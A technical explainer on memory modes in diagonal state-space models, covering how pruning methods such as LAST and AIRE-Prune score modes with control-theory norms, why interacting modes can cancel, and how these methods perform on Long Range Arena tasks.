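# What pruning and model-order reduction show about memory modes in state-space models

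## Modes, pruning and the question of separate memories

A state-space model is a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps its memory of the past in a fixed-size list of numbers called the state. Control engineers have long used the same equations to describe physical systems. Machine-learning researchers now train stacks of state-space layers on audio, images and text, largely because the usual alternative, the Transformer, needs computation that grows with the square of the sequence length.

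In the most common design, the state splits into many independent scalar memories, called modes. Each mode decays at its own rate, and no mode acts on another. Researchers have deleted many modes, mostly to reduce the computation models need. Gwak, Moon and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Adaptive State Pruning for Deep State Space Models*, removed a third of the modes from one family of trained models and lost about half a percentage point of accuracy on average. Padhy, Camacho and Mukhopadhyay (2026), in *AIRE-Prune*, removed 60.8% for an average loss of 0.29%. It is harder to tell whether such results reveal what any single mode does, and the answer depends largely on what it means to call modes "separate" memories.

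### What one mode stores

Two equations define a diagonal state-space layer:

x(k+1) = Λx(k) + Bu(k)

y(k) = Cx(k)

Here u(k) is the input at step k, with one entry for each channel (one of the parallel streams of numbers that run through the network). The state x(k) has n entries, one per mode, and y(k) is the output. The matrix B holds the input weights and C the output weights. The diagonal matrix Λ has the eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Many versions add a term Du(k), which passes the current input straight to the output without storing it.

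Because Λ is diagonal, each row of the update stands alone. At every step, mode i multiplies its content by λᵢ and adds a weighted copy of the new input. If the state starts at zero, unrolling the recurrence gives

xᵢ(k) = bᵢu(k−1) + λᵢbᵢu(k−2) + λᵢ²bᵢu(k−3) + …

where bᵢ is the i-th row of B. So a mode does not hold any particular past input. It holds one weighted sum of all of them, and two different histories that produce the same sum leave the same trace in that mode.

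The size of λ sets how fast the weights shrink. It must stay below 1, or the content can grow without limit. The half-life, meaning the number of steps after which an input counts for half as much, is ln(0.5)/ln|λ|. At |λ| = 0.9 it is about 6.6 steps, and at 0.999 about 693. Near 1, small changes in |λ| change the half-life greatly. A half-life of 16,384 steps, the length of the longest benchmark task below, needs |λ| of about 0.99996.

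Eigenvalues can also be complex. The mode's content then rotates by the angle of λ at each step, so the weights on past inputs oscillate as they fade, and the mode responds most strongly to inputs that rise and fall at a matching frequency. Since inputs and outputs are real, complex modes come in conjugate pairs, with equal decay and opposite angles, whose imaginary parts cancel in the output. A real oscillation therefore takes two modes, and deleting one requires deleting its partner too.

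The angles affect training. In *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences*, Orvieto, Smith and colleagues (2023) could not train their model on the 16,384-step task when the starting angles covered the full circle. With starting angles between 0 and π/10, so that each mode initially took at least 20 steps to complete a turn, the model reached 94.2%. It also needed each mode's input rescaled, because otherwise the slowly decaying modes dominate the fast ones. Under random input, the expected squared content of a mode settles near 1/(1−|λ|²) times that of a single input, which is about 5 at |λ| = 0.9 and about 500 at 0.999.

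### The families of layer

Designs differ in how they connect modes to channels. *On the Parameterization and Initialization of Diagonal State Space Models* (Gu, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) introduced S4D, which gives each channel its own small system with one input and one output. In such a system, a mode's input and output weights affect the output only through their product. Multiplying the input weight by ten and dividing the output weight by ten would make the stored number ten times larger but leave the output unchanged. The size of the stored number therefore does not indicate how important the mode is.

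S4D computes each λ from a learned continuous-time eigenvalue a and a learned step size Δ. In one common conversion, λ = exp(Δa). The real part of a controls decay and the imaginary part controls frequency. In the standard initialization, every a has real part −1/2 and Δ lies between 0.001 and 0.1, giving half-lives between about 14 and 1,386 steps. The modes of one channel share a single Δ, so they start with identical half-lives and differ only in frequency. Any differences in half-life within a channel must come from training.

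Smith, Warrington and Linderman (2022), in *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling*, replaced the bank of small systems with one system that all channels share. In their layer, S5, each mode reads a weighted mixture of all channels and writes to all of them. Orvieto and colleagues' Linear Recurrent Unit (LRU) shares modes in the same way but learns the size and angle of λ directly. Sharing cuts the number of modes sharply. For the longest task, Gwak and colleagues trained S4D layers with 256 channels and 64 modes per channel, or 16,384 modes per layer, whereas their S5 layers each had 256 modes for 128 channels.

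S4D, S5 and the LRU are all linear time-invariant, meaning λ, B and C are the same at every step. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) argued that this is a handicap for text, where a model has to keep some words and ignore others. Their example was a copying task in which the items to remember appear at irregular intervals among filler. A time-invariant layer does poorly on this task because it applies the same weights whatever the content. Their selective layer computes Δ, B and C afresh from the current input. The factor exp(Δa) then changes from step to step, so a position in the state no longer has a single half-life, and "state channel" is a safer name for it than "mode".

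*Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024) introduced Mamba's successor, Mamba-2, in which all the state channels in a head (a group of channels that the layer processes together) even share one decay factor at each step. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced the latest model in the family, which restores some of what that simplification removed by bringing back complex, rotating states. With these states, it solved synthetic tasks on which Mamba-2 did no better than guessing.

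### What surrounds the modes

Stacked linear layers would collapse into one linear system, so designers put nonlinear functions between the recurrences. Each of the six blocks in Orvieto and colleagues' network first normalises its input, then updates the modes with the linear recurrence, applies a gated nonlinear unit to the output at each time step separately, and adds back the block's original input through a skip connection. S4D applies its nonlinearity to each channel and then mixes the channels with a linear layer. S5 needs no extra mixing layer because its shared system has already combined the channels.

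This order matters when a mode is deleted. Up to y(k), the mode contributes one term to a sum. The nonlinearity then acts on the whole sum, so the effect of losing one term depends on the values of the others at that moment. Layer normalisation, in models that use it, divides by the spread of the entire vector, so a missing contribution can change the scale of everything that remains. The skip connection softens the effect of deletion, since the block's input still reaches the next block even if every mode is gone.

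Frequencies are also harder to interpret in deeper layers. Orvieto and colleagues argue that nonlinearities applied at each time step shift signal content towards higher frequencies, and that this partly explains why a stack of linear recurrences is so expressive. A mode in the fifth block with a period of 50 steps may therefore be responding to a rhythm that the earlier blocks produced rather than to a 50-step pattern in the data.

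### Why engineers want fewer modes

Pruning means removing parts of a trained network. Pruning mode i deletes λᵢ, its row of B and its column of C, and leaves the update rule of every other mode in that layer unchanged. Model-order reduction, an older practice from control engineering, replaces a linear system that has many state variables with a smaller one that behaves almost identically from input to output. Engineers use it for circuits, power grids and discretised physical equations. Deleting modes from a diagonal system is one version, called modal truncation. Another version, balanced truncation, changes the coordinates of the state before discarding anything. Recent pruning methods decide which modes to delete by ranking them with system norms, which measure how strongly a system passes signals from input to output.

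Researchers try to shrink the state because time and memory both grow in proportion to its dimension. Gu and Dao describe a trade-off between efficiency, which requires a small state, and effectiveness, which requires a state that holds all the necessary information from the context. When a language model generates text, the hardware reads and rewrites the state for every new token, and moving this data limits speed more than the arithmetic does. Lahoti and colleagues matched Mamba-2's perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) with a state of 64 instead of 128, which roughly halved the time per token. Large hybrid models now combine layers of this general type with attention, the core mechanism of the Transformer, so the saving matters commercially.

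Another, simpler reason to expect surplus modes is that designers fix the state dimension before training, and it is safer to choose one that is too large than too small. Gwak and colleagues point out that designers have had no good method for choosing it.

### The benchmark tasks

Most of the pruning experiments on time-invariant layers use the Long Range Arena, six classification tasks that Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2020) assembled to test models on long inputs. The table gives the accuracy of the standard Transformer in their original tests and of the unpruned S5 models that Gwak and colleagues trained. Chance is the score from guessing uniformly among the classes.

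| Task | What the model must decide | Steps | Chance | Transformer | S5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | The value, 0 to 9, of a nested expression with operators such as maximum and median | up to 2,048 | 10% | 36.37% | 61.48% |
| Text | Whether a film review is favourable, read byte by byte | up to 4,096 | 50% | 64.27% | 88.88% |
| Retrieval | Whether a citation links two papers | 4,000 for each paper | 50% | 57.46% | 91.20% |
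| Image | Which of ten classes a small greyscale picture belongs to, read pixel by pixel | 1,024 | 10% | 42.44% | 87.30% |
| Pathfinder | Whether a dashed path joins two circles, among distractor paths | 1,024 | 50% | 71.40% | 95.15% |
| Path-X | The same question on a larger image | 16,384 | 50% | no learning | 98.41% |

None of the Transformer variants that Tay and colleagues tested learned anything on Path-X, so success on it became a selling point for state-space models. Some pruning studies also use Speech Commands, in which the model must identify which of 35 words is spoken in a clip of 16,000 audio samples. Chance accuracy is just under 3%.

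Pruning results are best read against each task's chance level. An accuracy of 57% on ListOps is close to that of the full S5 model, while 57% on Pathfinder is not far from the 50% expected from guessing. Sequence lengths can also mislead. *SCROLLS* (2022), a later benchmark for long texts, points out that reading text byte by byte inflates its length, and that 4,000 bytes amount to fewer than 1,000 words. Most important for the study of modes, every task uses a single label for a whole sequence, so a fall in accuracy gives little indication of which ability the model lost.

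### Three meanings of "separable"

Discussions of modes can slide between three claims, all of which the word "separable" might cover.

The weakest sense in which modes are separate is additivity. In a time-invariant diagonal layer, the output before the nonlinearity is exactly the sum of the modes' contributions, plus the direct term if there is one. This follows from the algebra, so it holds for every such layer, trained or untrained. In a related sense, *Online learning of long-range dependencies* (2023) calls each complex unit of an LRU an "independent recurrent module" because the state of one unit does not affect how the others evolve. Padhy and colleagues use "mode-separable" in a computational sense, to mean that one can calculate each mode's importance score without solving a large matrix equation.

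A mode is removable if the model performs about as well without it. Pruning experiments measure this for a particular trained model on a particular test.

The strongest claim is that a mode performs an identifiable function. This means that some specific behaviour depends on that mode, whatever other modes are present, and that losing the mode damages that behaviour but leaves others intact. Additivity and removability do not imply this claim, which is the one that matters for interpretability, the study of what the internal parts of a neural network compute.

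Even when the contributions of two modes simply add, the modes can together produce a response that neither produces alone. For example, suppose two modes have eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.8, input weights of 1, and output weights of 1 and −1. An input that entered the state j steps before the newest one then has weight 0.9ʲ − 0.8ʲ in the output. This weight is zero for the newest input, rises to a peak of about 0.27 at j = 6, and then fades, so the pair acts as a delayed response. Each mode on its own responds most strongly to the newest input, so deleting either one removes the delay.

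Whether a mode can be removed also doesn't settle whether it is a separate memory. If accuracy on Text holds up without the mode, the mode may have done nothing, other modes may have compensated for its loss, or it may have served a purpose that classifying film reviews does not test. Even a large drop in accuracy is ambiguous, because deleting the mode may have upset the balance of a sum, as in the example, without removing any function that the mode performed by itself.

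Gwak and colleagues found that S4D models tolerated less pruning on average than S5 models, 25% of modes against 33%. They suggested that this was likely because S4D ties its modes to particular channels, so that "each state is given a certain role". This explanation is possible, but the results varied by task. S4D tolerated more pruning than S5 on ListOps, Text and Retrieval, and less on Image, Pathfinder and Path-X. Tying a mode to a channel also fixes only where it reads and writes, not what it contributes to the model's behaviour, and accuracy on whole tasks cannot show that contribution.

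## What theory says about a mode's separate contribution

Before the nonlinearity, the output of a time-invariant layer is a sum of one term per mode. The main pruning methods score the size of each term using one of two norms from control theory. These scores describe well what the layer loses when a single mode is removed. When several modes are removed at once, the loss also depends on how their contributions reinforce or cancel each other, which a score for one mode cannot include.

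### The transfer function as a sum

A layer's transfer function describes how the layer changes the strength and timing of each frequency in its input. Engineers obtain it with the Z-transform, which turns a sequence u(0), u(1), u(2), … into the function U(z) = u(0) + u(1)z⁻¹ + u(2)z⁻² + …. If the state starts at zero, moving a sequence forward by one step corresponds to multiplying its transform by z. Leaving out the direct term Du(k), the two equations of the layer become

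zX(z) = ΛX(z) + BU(z)

Y(z) = CX(z)

Solving the first equation for X(z) and substituting it into the second gives Y(z) = G(z)U(z), with G(z) = C(zI − Λ)⁻¹B. Because Λ is diagonal, inverting zI − Λ only means taking the reciprocal of each entry, so the product splits into n pieces:

G(z) = C₁B₁/(z − λ₁) + C₂B₂/(z − λ₂) + … + CₙBₙ/(z − λₙ)

Here Cᵢ is the i-th column of C and Bᵢ the i-th row of B. Each product CᵢBᵢ is a rank-one matrix, so the mode receives a single weighted mixture of channels and writes its content back along a single direction. In an S5 layer with 128 channels, CᵢBᵢ has 16,384 entries, but all its columns are multiples of Cᵢ.

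Deleting mode i removes only the i-th term of the sum, so the error in the layer's linear output is exactly that term's response, Gᵢ. Deleting several modes produces an error equal to the sum of their responses.

### Two scores for one mode

The H-infinity norm is the largest gain a system can produce at any frequency. The gain at a frequency of θ radians per step is the most that the matrix G(e^{jθ}) can stretch an input vector. A signal's energy is the sum of its squared values over time, and the output energy is at most the input energy times the square of the H-infinity norm.

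For a single mode the calculation is short. The matrix CᵢBᵢ stretches a vector by at most ‖Cᵢ‖‖Bᵢ‖, the product of the lengths of the two weight vectors. The denominator e^{jθ} − λᵢ is smallest when θ equals the angle of λᵢ, and its size there is 1 − |λᵢ|. The squared norm is therefore

‖Gᵢ‖∞² = (‖Cᵢ‖‖Bᵢ‖)² / (1 − |λᵢ|)²

Gwak and colleagues build their pruning method, LAST (short for layer-adaptive state pruning), on this score.

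The H2 norm measures total response instead of peak gain. Suppose a unit impulse enters one channel, and one adds up the squared outputs over all later steps, then repeats this for every channel. The sum is the squared H2 norm. A single mode responds to the impulse with CᵢBᵢ, then λᵢCᵢBᵢ, then λᵢ²CᵢBᵢ and so on, and the squared sizes form a geometric series with the sum

Eᵢ = (‖Cᵢ‖‖Bᵢ‖)² / (1 − |λᵢ|²)

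Padhy and colleagues use this score in AIRE-Prune. The score also equals the mode's average output power when the input is white noise, which has equal power at all frequencies.

Dividing the first score by the second gives (1 + |λ|)/(1 − |λ|). The weights cancel, so how much the two methods disagree about a single mode depends only on how slowly it decays. The table shows both scores for a mode with ‖Cᵢ‖‖Bᵢ‖ = 1.

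| Size of λ | Half-life in steps | Squared H-infinity norm | Squared H2 norm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 100 | 5.26 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 10,000 | 50.3 | 199 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 1,000,000 | 500 | 1,999 |

The H-infinity score assumes that the input continually drives the mode at the mode's own frequency. A slow mode accumulates such an input over hundreds of steps, whereas successive white-noise inputs largely offset one another. This difference can reverse the ranking of two modes, such as a fast one with |λ| = 0.9 and a weight product of 1 and a slow one with |λ| = 0.999 and a weight product of 0.05. Their H-infinity scores are 100 and 2,500, so the slow mode ranks higher under LAST's basic score. Their H2 scores are 5.26 and 1.25, so the fast mode ranks higher under AIRE-Prune's.

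Gwak and colleagues report that their method tended to delete modes that decay fast or oscillate at high frequency. The formula directly explains the first tendency. The angle of λ appears in neither score, but frequency still affects the scores through the layer's conversion of its learned continuous-time parameters into discrete ones. The conversion these models use multiplies the learned input weights of a mode with continuous-time eigenvalue a by (λ − 1)/a. If a has an imaginary part of 1,000, which the researchers did find in trained models, the multiplier's magnitude is below 0.002. For a slow mode that does not oscillate, with a step size Δ of 0.1, it is about 0.1. Given equal learned weights and equal decay, the high-frequency mode would score more than 2,000 times lower. Both scores are computed from the parameters alone, so a low score does not mean that the frequency is unimportant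 for the task.

Control engineers are used to this dependence on the choice of norm. In *Optimal Modal Truncation*, Vuillemin, Maillard and Poussot-Vassal (2020) constructed a system with eight modes in four pairs and asked which single pair to keep. The table gives the remaining error for each choice under four norms.

| Pair kept | H2 | H2, frequencies up to 0.1 rad/s only | H2, first 0.2 seconds only | H-infinity |
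|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-damped resonance at 10 rad/s | 87.07 | 5.21 | 71.40 | 60.07 |
| Two slow decays | 106.89 | 4.90 | 89.37 | 60.05 |
| Resonance at 1,000 rad/s | 88.04 | 9.26 | 65.16 | 60.06 |
| Lightly damped resonance at 100 rad/s | 89.74 | 9.27 | 84.22 | 56.25 |

The best pair of modes to keep is different in each column. The slow decays are the best pair for low frequencies but the worst for total energy. Even in a small linear system with known equations, which mode is most important depends on the criterion.

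### What two modes do together

Both scores treat a mode as if it were the whole layer. To see what they leave out, one can expand the energy of the complete layer. Its impulse response at each step is a sum of n matrices, and squaring a sum produces products of different terms as well as squares:

‖G‖₂² = E₁ + E₂ + … + Eₙ + (one cross term for every pair of modes)

The cross term for modes i and j is

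2 Re[ (CᵢᴴCⱼ)(BⱼBᵢᴴ) / (1 − λ̄ᵢλⱼ) ]

where Re takes the real part, the raised H marks a conjugate transpose and the bar a complex conjugate. The first bracket measures how far the two modes write in the same direction, and the second how far they read from the same direction. The denominator measures how similar their decay and frequency are. A cross term can be positive or negative, and it can be as large as 2√(EᵢEⱼ).

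In a layer with one input and one output, two modes with eigenvalues 0.90 and 0.89 and weight products +1 and −1 each look important alone but do almost nothing together. Their separate energies are 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26 and 1/(1 − 0.7921) = 4.81, and the cross term is −2/(1 − 0.801) = −10.05. The joint energy is the sum of these three terms, about 0.02. The H-infinity norm shows the same cancellation, with squared gains of 100 and 83 for the separate modes and 0.83 for the pair.

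The scores correctly reflect the effect of deleting one of these modes alone. Deleting only the first produces an error with an energy of 5.26, about 230 times the energy of the original joint output. Deleting both produces an error with an energy of 0.02. A researcher who tested the modes one at a time would conclude that both were essential, and a method that ranks modes by their separate scores would keep both, although removing both would have hardly any effect on the layer's output.

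There is also no natural way to divide the joint energy between the two modes. If each mode received half of the cross term, the shares would add up to the correct total under the inner product that gives the H2 norm. *Linear time-periodic dynamical systems* (2017), a paper on model reduction, sets out this inner product. But the shares here would be 0.24 and −0.22, so the second mode would have a negative share of the energy. Adding a third, overlapping mode to the layer would also change both shares.

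Suppose that a layer has 100 weak modes, with eigenvalues all very close to 0.9 and a weight product of 0.1 each, and one strong mode with the same eigenvalue and a weight product of 1. Each weak mode has an energy of 0.053, and the strong mode has 5.26. Pruning the lowest-energy modes first deletes all the weak modes before the strong one. But the weak modes' contributions have the same sign and add up, so together they act like one mode with a weight product of 10, whose energy is 526. Deleting them all therefore removes a component with 100 times the energy of the strong mode, and 100 times the sum of the weak modes' separate energies.

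In this case the error grows with the square of the number of modes deleted. Deleting one weak mode produces an error of 0.053, deleting two produces 0.21, and deleting ten produces 5.3. Small losses at low pruning ratios therefore do not predict the losses at higher ones. A single mode with a weight product of 10 could replace all hundred modes, but modal truncation cannot exploit this redundancy because it leaves the surviving weights unchanged.

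Cancellation can also be useful. In the delayed response from the previous section, with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.8 and output weights 1 and −1, the separate energies are 5.26 and 2.78 and the cross term is −7.14. These add up to 0.90, the energy of the delayed response.

Longer delays require more severe cancellation. Suppose a layer with real eigenvalues 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 should give no weight to the two newest inputs and a weight of 1 to the third. The only weight products that achieve this are 50, −100 and 50. The separate energies sum to about 45,800, while the joint energy is about 910. The layer's weight on any past input stays below 8.2.

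Ran-Milo, Lumbroso and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Benefits of Complex Parameterizations for Structured State Space Models*, proved that this problem is general for layers with only real eigenvalues. Their first theorem considers a slowly decaying oscillation, which a single complex mode can produce if the layer outputs the real part of the mode's content. A real layer's response is a sum of decaying exponentials, which can change sign only about as many times as it has terms. To reproduce the oscillation for t steps with a total error of at most ε, a real layer needs at least about t/9 − 1 − 4ε modes. For 900 steps and a small error, it needs at least about 99 real modes to replace the one complex mode.

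Adding real modes does not remove the difficulty. In the second theorem of Ran-Milo and colleagues, the real layer has enough modes to match any target response up to time t. But for many bounded targets, including a plain delay and most random responses, either the number of modes or the size of the weights must still grow exponentially with t. If the number of modes stays moderate, the weights become very large while the total response stays small, so the modes' contributions must nearly cancel, and every mode would score as highly important.

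The theorem does not establish how common such balances are in trained networks. Ran-Milo and colleagues argue that gradient descent cannot reach weights of exponential size, which would mean that a layer with real eigenvalues fails to learn the target at all. S4D, S5 and the LRU use complex eigenvalues, so moderate weights are enough. All that carries over to these models is the possibility that modes with large scores have a small joint effect, which nothing in the algebra of a diagonal layer rules out.

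### Whether the published bounds hold

Gwak and colleagues justify LAST with an upper bound on the error caused by removing a set of modes. They state that the energy of the error at the layer's output is at most the energy of the input times the sum of the removed modes' squared H-infinity norms. If this were true, deleting the modes with the smallest scores would minimise the bound.

The proof, in their Appendix B.2, has an error in one step. The researchers write the output error as a sum of terms GᵢU, then cite the triangle inequality to bound the squared norm of the sum by the sum of the squared norms. The triangle inequality applies to norms, not to their squares. For example, if two identical modes each produce an output of norm 1, the squared norm of the sum is 4, while the squared norms add up to 2. With m such modes, the squared norm of the sum is m² and the claimed bound is m.

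The norm of the error is at most the sum of the unsquared norms ‖Gᵢ‖∞ over the deleted modes, times the norm of the input. Vuillemin and colleagues give the continuous-time form of this standard result for modal truncation, and Gwak and colleagues state it correctly in the last sentence of the same appendix. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared error is also at most m times the sum that LAST uses, where m is the number of deleted modes. Deleting 30% of the modes in an S5 layer with 256 modes gives m of about 77, so LAST's bound could be too small by a factor of up to 77. Ranking by score still minimises both corrected bounds for a fixed number of deletions within one layer, so the order of deletion there doesn't change.

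A smaller error is the proof's assumption that GELU, a common activation function, never enlarges the difference between two inputs. GELU's slope reaches about 1.13, so the squared bound needs an extra factor of about 1.27 for each layer, or about 4.3 over six layers. This factor is the same for every mode, so it does not affect the ranking either.

When only one mode is deleted, the problem with the sum does not arise, because there is only one term. The energy of the error before the nonlinearity is at most ‖Gᵢ‖∞² times the energy of the input, and under white noise the error's average power is exactly Eᵢ. Gwak and colleagues need only this case for their bound on the whole model, because they consider removing one more mode from a model that may already have lost others. Apart from the GELU factor, their argument holds for the network it describes, a plain chain of linear layers and activations.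 The S5 models in their experiments also contain batch normalisation, which the chain leaves out.

Complex modes have to be removed in conjugate pairs, so even the smallest possible deletion involves a cross term. Two conjugate modes with eigenvalues of magnitude 0.9 and real weight products of 1 each have an energy of 5.26 on their own. If they rotate a quarter circle per step, the cross term is 1.1 and the joint energy is 11.6. If they rotate very slowly, the cross term approaches 10.5 and the joint energy approaches 21. Similarly, the squared gain of a pair can reach four times that of one member, which is double the sum of the two members' squared gains.

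The comparison between layers involves another approximation. The model-level bound divides a mode's squared norm by the squared norm of everything left in its layer, including the cross terms. LAST instead divides by the sum of the separate squared scores of that mode and all the stronger ones. In a layer dominated by the cancelling pair above, this sum would be about 183, whereas the pair's true squared gain is 0.83. A third mode with a squared gain of 1 would then receive a score of about 0.005 and look dispensable, even though its peak gain exceeds that of the pair. AIRE-Prune normalises its energies in the same way, so the same objection applies.

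Padhy and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the energies of modes add. In the main text, they say that a layer's energy is approximately the sum of its modes' energies. In Appendix A.1.3, they say the sum is exact when the modes' contributions are orthogonal, but in Appendix B.2 they write it as an equality without repeating that condition. For the pair with eigenvalues 0.90 and 0.89, this equality would give an energy of 10.07, while the true value is 0.02.

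The main text also estimates how much the layer's energy falls when modes are deleted and treats this as the distortion, but the two quantities are different. By this estimate, deleting the first mode of the cancelling pair should lower the energy by 5.26. The energy actually rises from 0.02 to 4.81, because nothing cancels the second mode any more. The energy of the error is still 5.26, so the score gives the distortion correctly here, but the main text is wrong to explain it as a fall in output energy.

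Appendix B.5 of the same paper derives a valid limit on the worst-case error. It starts from the sum of the deleted modes' unsquared H-infinity norms (their peak gains) and converts each norm into an energy through the ratio derived earlier, since ‖Gᵢ‖∞ = √Eᵢ · √((1 + |λᵢ|)/(1 − |λᵢ|)). It then applies the factor of the slowest deleted mode to all of them. The resulting limit can't be tighter than the sum of peak gains, because the derivation starts from that sum and each step can only enlarge it. Padhy and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that it can be tighter when many weak modes are deleted together. For example, if a mode with |λ| = 0.9 is deleted together with one at 0.999, the first contributes about 103 to the new limit and only 10 to the sum of peak gains.

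Even the valid bounds cannot show whether two modes cancel and so have little effect together. For the pair with eigenvalues 0.90 and 0.89, the sum of unsquared norms allows a squared error of up to 364 times the input energy, but the true maximum is 0.83 times.

### When modes contribute separately

The energies add exactly when every cross term is zero. The cross term between two modes is zero if they write in orthogonal directions or read from orthogonal directions. Different eigenvalues alone do not make it zero, because the factor 1/(1 − λ̄ᵢλⱼ) can be small but is never zero.

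Whether modes contribute separately depends partly on the layer's design. In S4D, modes in different channels have no cross terms in the layer's output, while modes in the same channel are separated only by decay and frequency. In S5, any two modes can interact. With 128 channels, however, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.09, and the cross term contains the product of two such cosines, which is below 0.01. Additivity would therefore be a fair approximation for a layer with random weights. It may not remain so after training, which could favor similar read and write directions for modes that work together.

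A difference in frequency separates two modes' contributions most when both modes decay slowly. If two modes read and write identically and their eigenvalues' angles differ by 0.1 radians, the cross term can reach only about 20% of its maximum, 2√(EᵢEⱼ), when both eigenvalues have magnitude 0.99, compared with 90% when both have magnitude 0.9. The slower modes overlap less because they respond to narrower bands of frequency.

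Vuillemin and colleagues formulate the choice of which modes to keep as an exact optimisation problem that accounts for interactions between modes. They build a matrix with each mode's separate energy on the diagonal and the interactions off it. The squared H2 error from deleting a set of modes is the sum of all entries whose row and column both belong to deleted modes. If the matrix were diagonal, ranking the modes by energy would solve the problem. Otherwise one has to search through sets of modes, and the number of sets grows quickly with the number of modes.

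The researchers tried this on a benchmark model of a flexible structure with 270 modes in 135 conjugate pairs. They wanted to keep five pairs, which can be chosen in more than 100 million ways. Their search started from the ranking by separate norms and found only three improvements, so the simple ranking was almost optimal. They attribute this to some modes having large weight products, which makes the dominant ones easy to distinguish, and warn that the choice may be less clear in systems with well-damped dynamics. The simple ranking could do worse in a trained layer, which may contain many modes that decay within a few steps and need not have a few with much larger weight products than the rest.

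The norms do not apply to Mamba-type layers, because the recurrence changes with the input, but one can measure the cross terms directly on real text. In *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models*, Bhattacharya (2026) records what each state channel adds to the output at every step. Multiplying these contributions pairwise and summing over a stretch of text gives a matrix whose diagonal entries are energies and whose off-diagonal entries are interactions, much as in the linear case. In the original Mamba design, this matrix gives the exact output error from deleting any set of state channels. Bhattacharya compared the predictions with real deletions in 4,464 configurations and found a median deviation of about one part in a million.

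Bhattacharya also compared two rules for choosing which state channels to keep. One keeps a fixed set, and the other ranks the channels again for each stretch of text. Across layers, the ratio between the two rules' errors was much the same with or without the cross terms, with a correlation of 0.96. The cross terms made a visible difference mainly in the final layers of the smaller models, where the two rules performed almost equally. This is some evidence that separate energies are adequate for comparing selection rules, but weaker evidence that the state channels act separately, because cross terms that raised both errors in the same proportion would leave the ratio unchanged.

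## Deleting single modes from trained models

The scores described above ignore how modes interact, so experiments are needed to test whether they identify modes that a trained network can do without. Most of these experiments on time-invariant layers have used two algorithms, LAST (Gwak et al., NeurIPS 2024) and AIRE-Prune (Padhy et al., ICLR 2026). Both delete modes from a trained network, which is then tested without retraining. The remaining modes therefore cannot adjust to compensate for the deleted ones, which makes the results easier to interpret than those from methods that retrain.

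### How the algorithms choose modes

LAST scores a mode by its squared H-infinity norm and AIRE-Prune by its squared H2 norm. Otherwise the two algorithms follow the same steps:

1. Compute the score of every mode in every layer from its eigenvalue and weights.
2. Sort the modes within each layer from the highest score to the lowest.
3. Divide each score by the running sum, which is the mode's own score plus all the higher scores in its layer.
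4. Pool the resulting ratios from all layers and set one threshold, so that the desired share of modes falls below it.
5. Set the parameters of those modes to zero, which researchers call masking.
6. Measure the accuracy of the network with everything else unchanged.

The third step puts layers of different strength on a common scale. The table shows this step for two invented layers with four entries each. Each entry represents one conjugate pair.

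| Layer | Score | Running sum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong layer | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Strong layer | 20 | 120 | 0.167 |
| Strong layer | 5 | 125 | 0.040 |
| Strong layer | 1 | 126 | 0.008 |
| Weak layer | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Weak layer | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.429 |
| Weak layer | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.222 |
| Weak layer | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.100 |

To delete half of the eight entries, the algorithm removes the four with the lowest ratios (0.008, 0.040, 0.100 and 0.167). Three of these are in the strong layer and one is in the weak layer. Ranking by raw score would delete the entire weak layer, because even its highest score is below 1. Taking equal shares would remove two entries from each layer. Gwak and colleagues tested all three approaches, calling the raw ranking "Global" and the equal shares "Uniform".

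Dividing each score by the running sum never changes the order within a layer, because the scores can only shrink down the list and the running sum can only grow. LAST, Global and Uniform therefore delete the modes of any one layer in the same order, and differ only in how many they delete from each layer.

The strongest entry in a layer always has a ratio of 1, so in principle no threshold can empty a layer. The ratio also differs between equally strong modes. Ten modes with identical scores receive ratios of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10, so the last one in the sorted list looks ten times less important than the first, although the two are interchangeable. A low ratio can therefore mean either that a mode is weak or that the layer has many others like it.

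### What LAST removed

Gwak and colleagues trained S5 models on ten tasks, with three random seeds each. The tasks were the six Long Range Arena tasks, Speech Commands, and three image tasks that present pictures pixel by pixel: handwritten digits, the same digits with the pixels in a fixed shuffled order, and small colour photographs. They also trained S4D models on all but the two digit tasks.

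For each task, they tried pruning ratios in steps of 10% and reported the highest ratio at which LAST lost less than one percentage point. They then tested the other rules at that ratio. This procedure ensures that LAST's average loss is below one point, so the finding is how many modes it could remove within that limit. Choosing the ratio this way also favours LAST, since another rule might have done well at a slightly lower ratio. The table gives the S5 results.

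| Task | Modes per layer | Removed | Full model | LAST | Global | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 16 | 0% | 61.48 | 61.48 | 61.48 | 61.48 |
| Text | 192 | 60% | 88.88 | 88.52 | 88.56 | 82.49 |
| Retrieval | 256 | 50% | 91.20 | 90.42 | 90.93 | 90.29 |
| Image | 384 | 30% | 87.30 | 86.34 | 87.04 | 86.45 |
| Pathfinder | 256 | 30% | 95.15 | 94.45 | 57.20 | 71.38 |
| Path-X | 256 | 30% | 98.41 | 97.95 | 69.21 | 90.90 |
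| Speech Commands | 128 | 20% | 96.43 | 96.31 | 96.21 | 96.20 |
| Digits | 128 | 50% | 99.55 | 99.01 | 98.75 | 99.26 |
| Shuffled digits | 128 | 30% | 98.39 | 98.09 | 93.59 | 96.32 |
| Colour photographs | 384 | 30% | 88.52 | 87.53 | 87.22 | 87.37 |

On average, LAST removed 33% of the modes and lost 0.52 points, while Global lost 7.51 and Uniform 4.32. Most of LAST's advantage comes from a few tasks. Pathfinder and Path-X account for almost nine tenths of Global's total loss, and Global did slightly better than LAST on Text, Retrieval and Image. All three rules delete modes in the same order within a layer, so these differences reflect how the rules divide deletions among layers and don't show whether the score ranks modes correctly within a layer.

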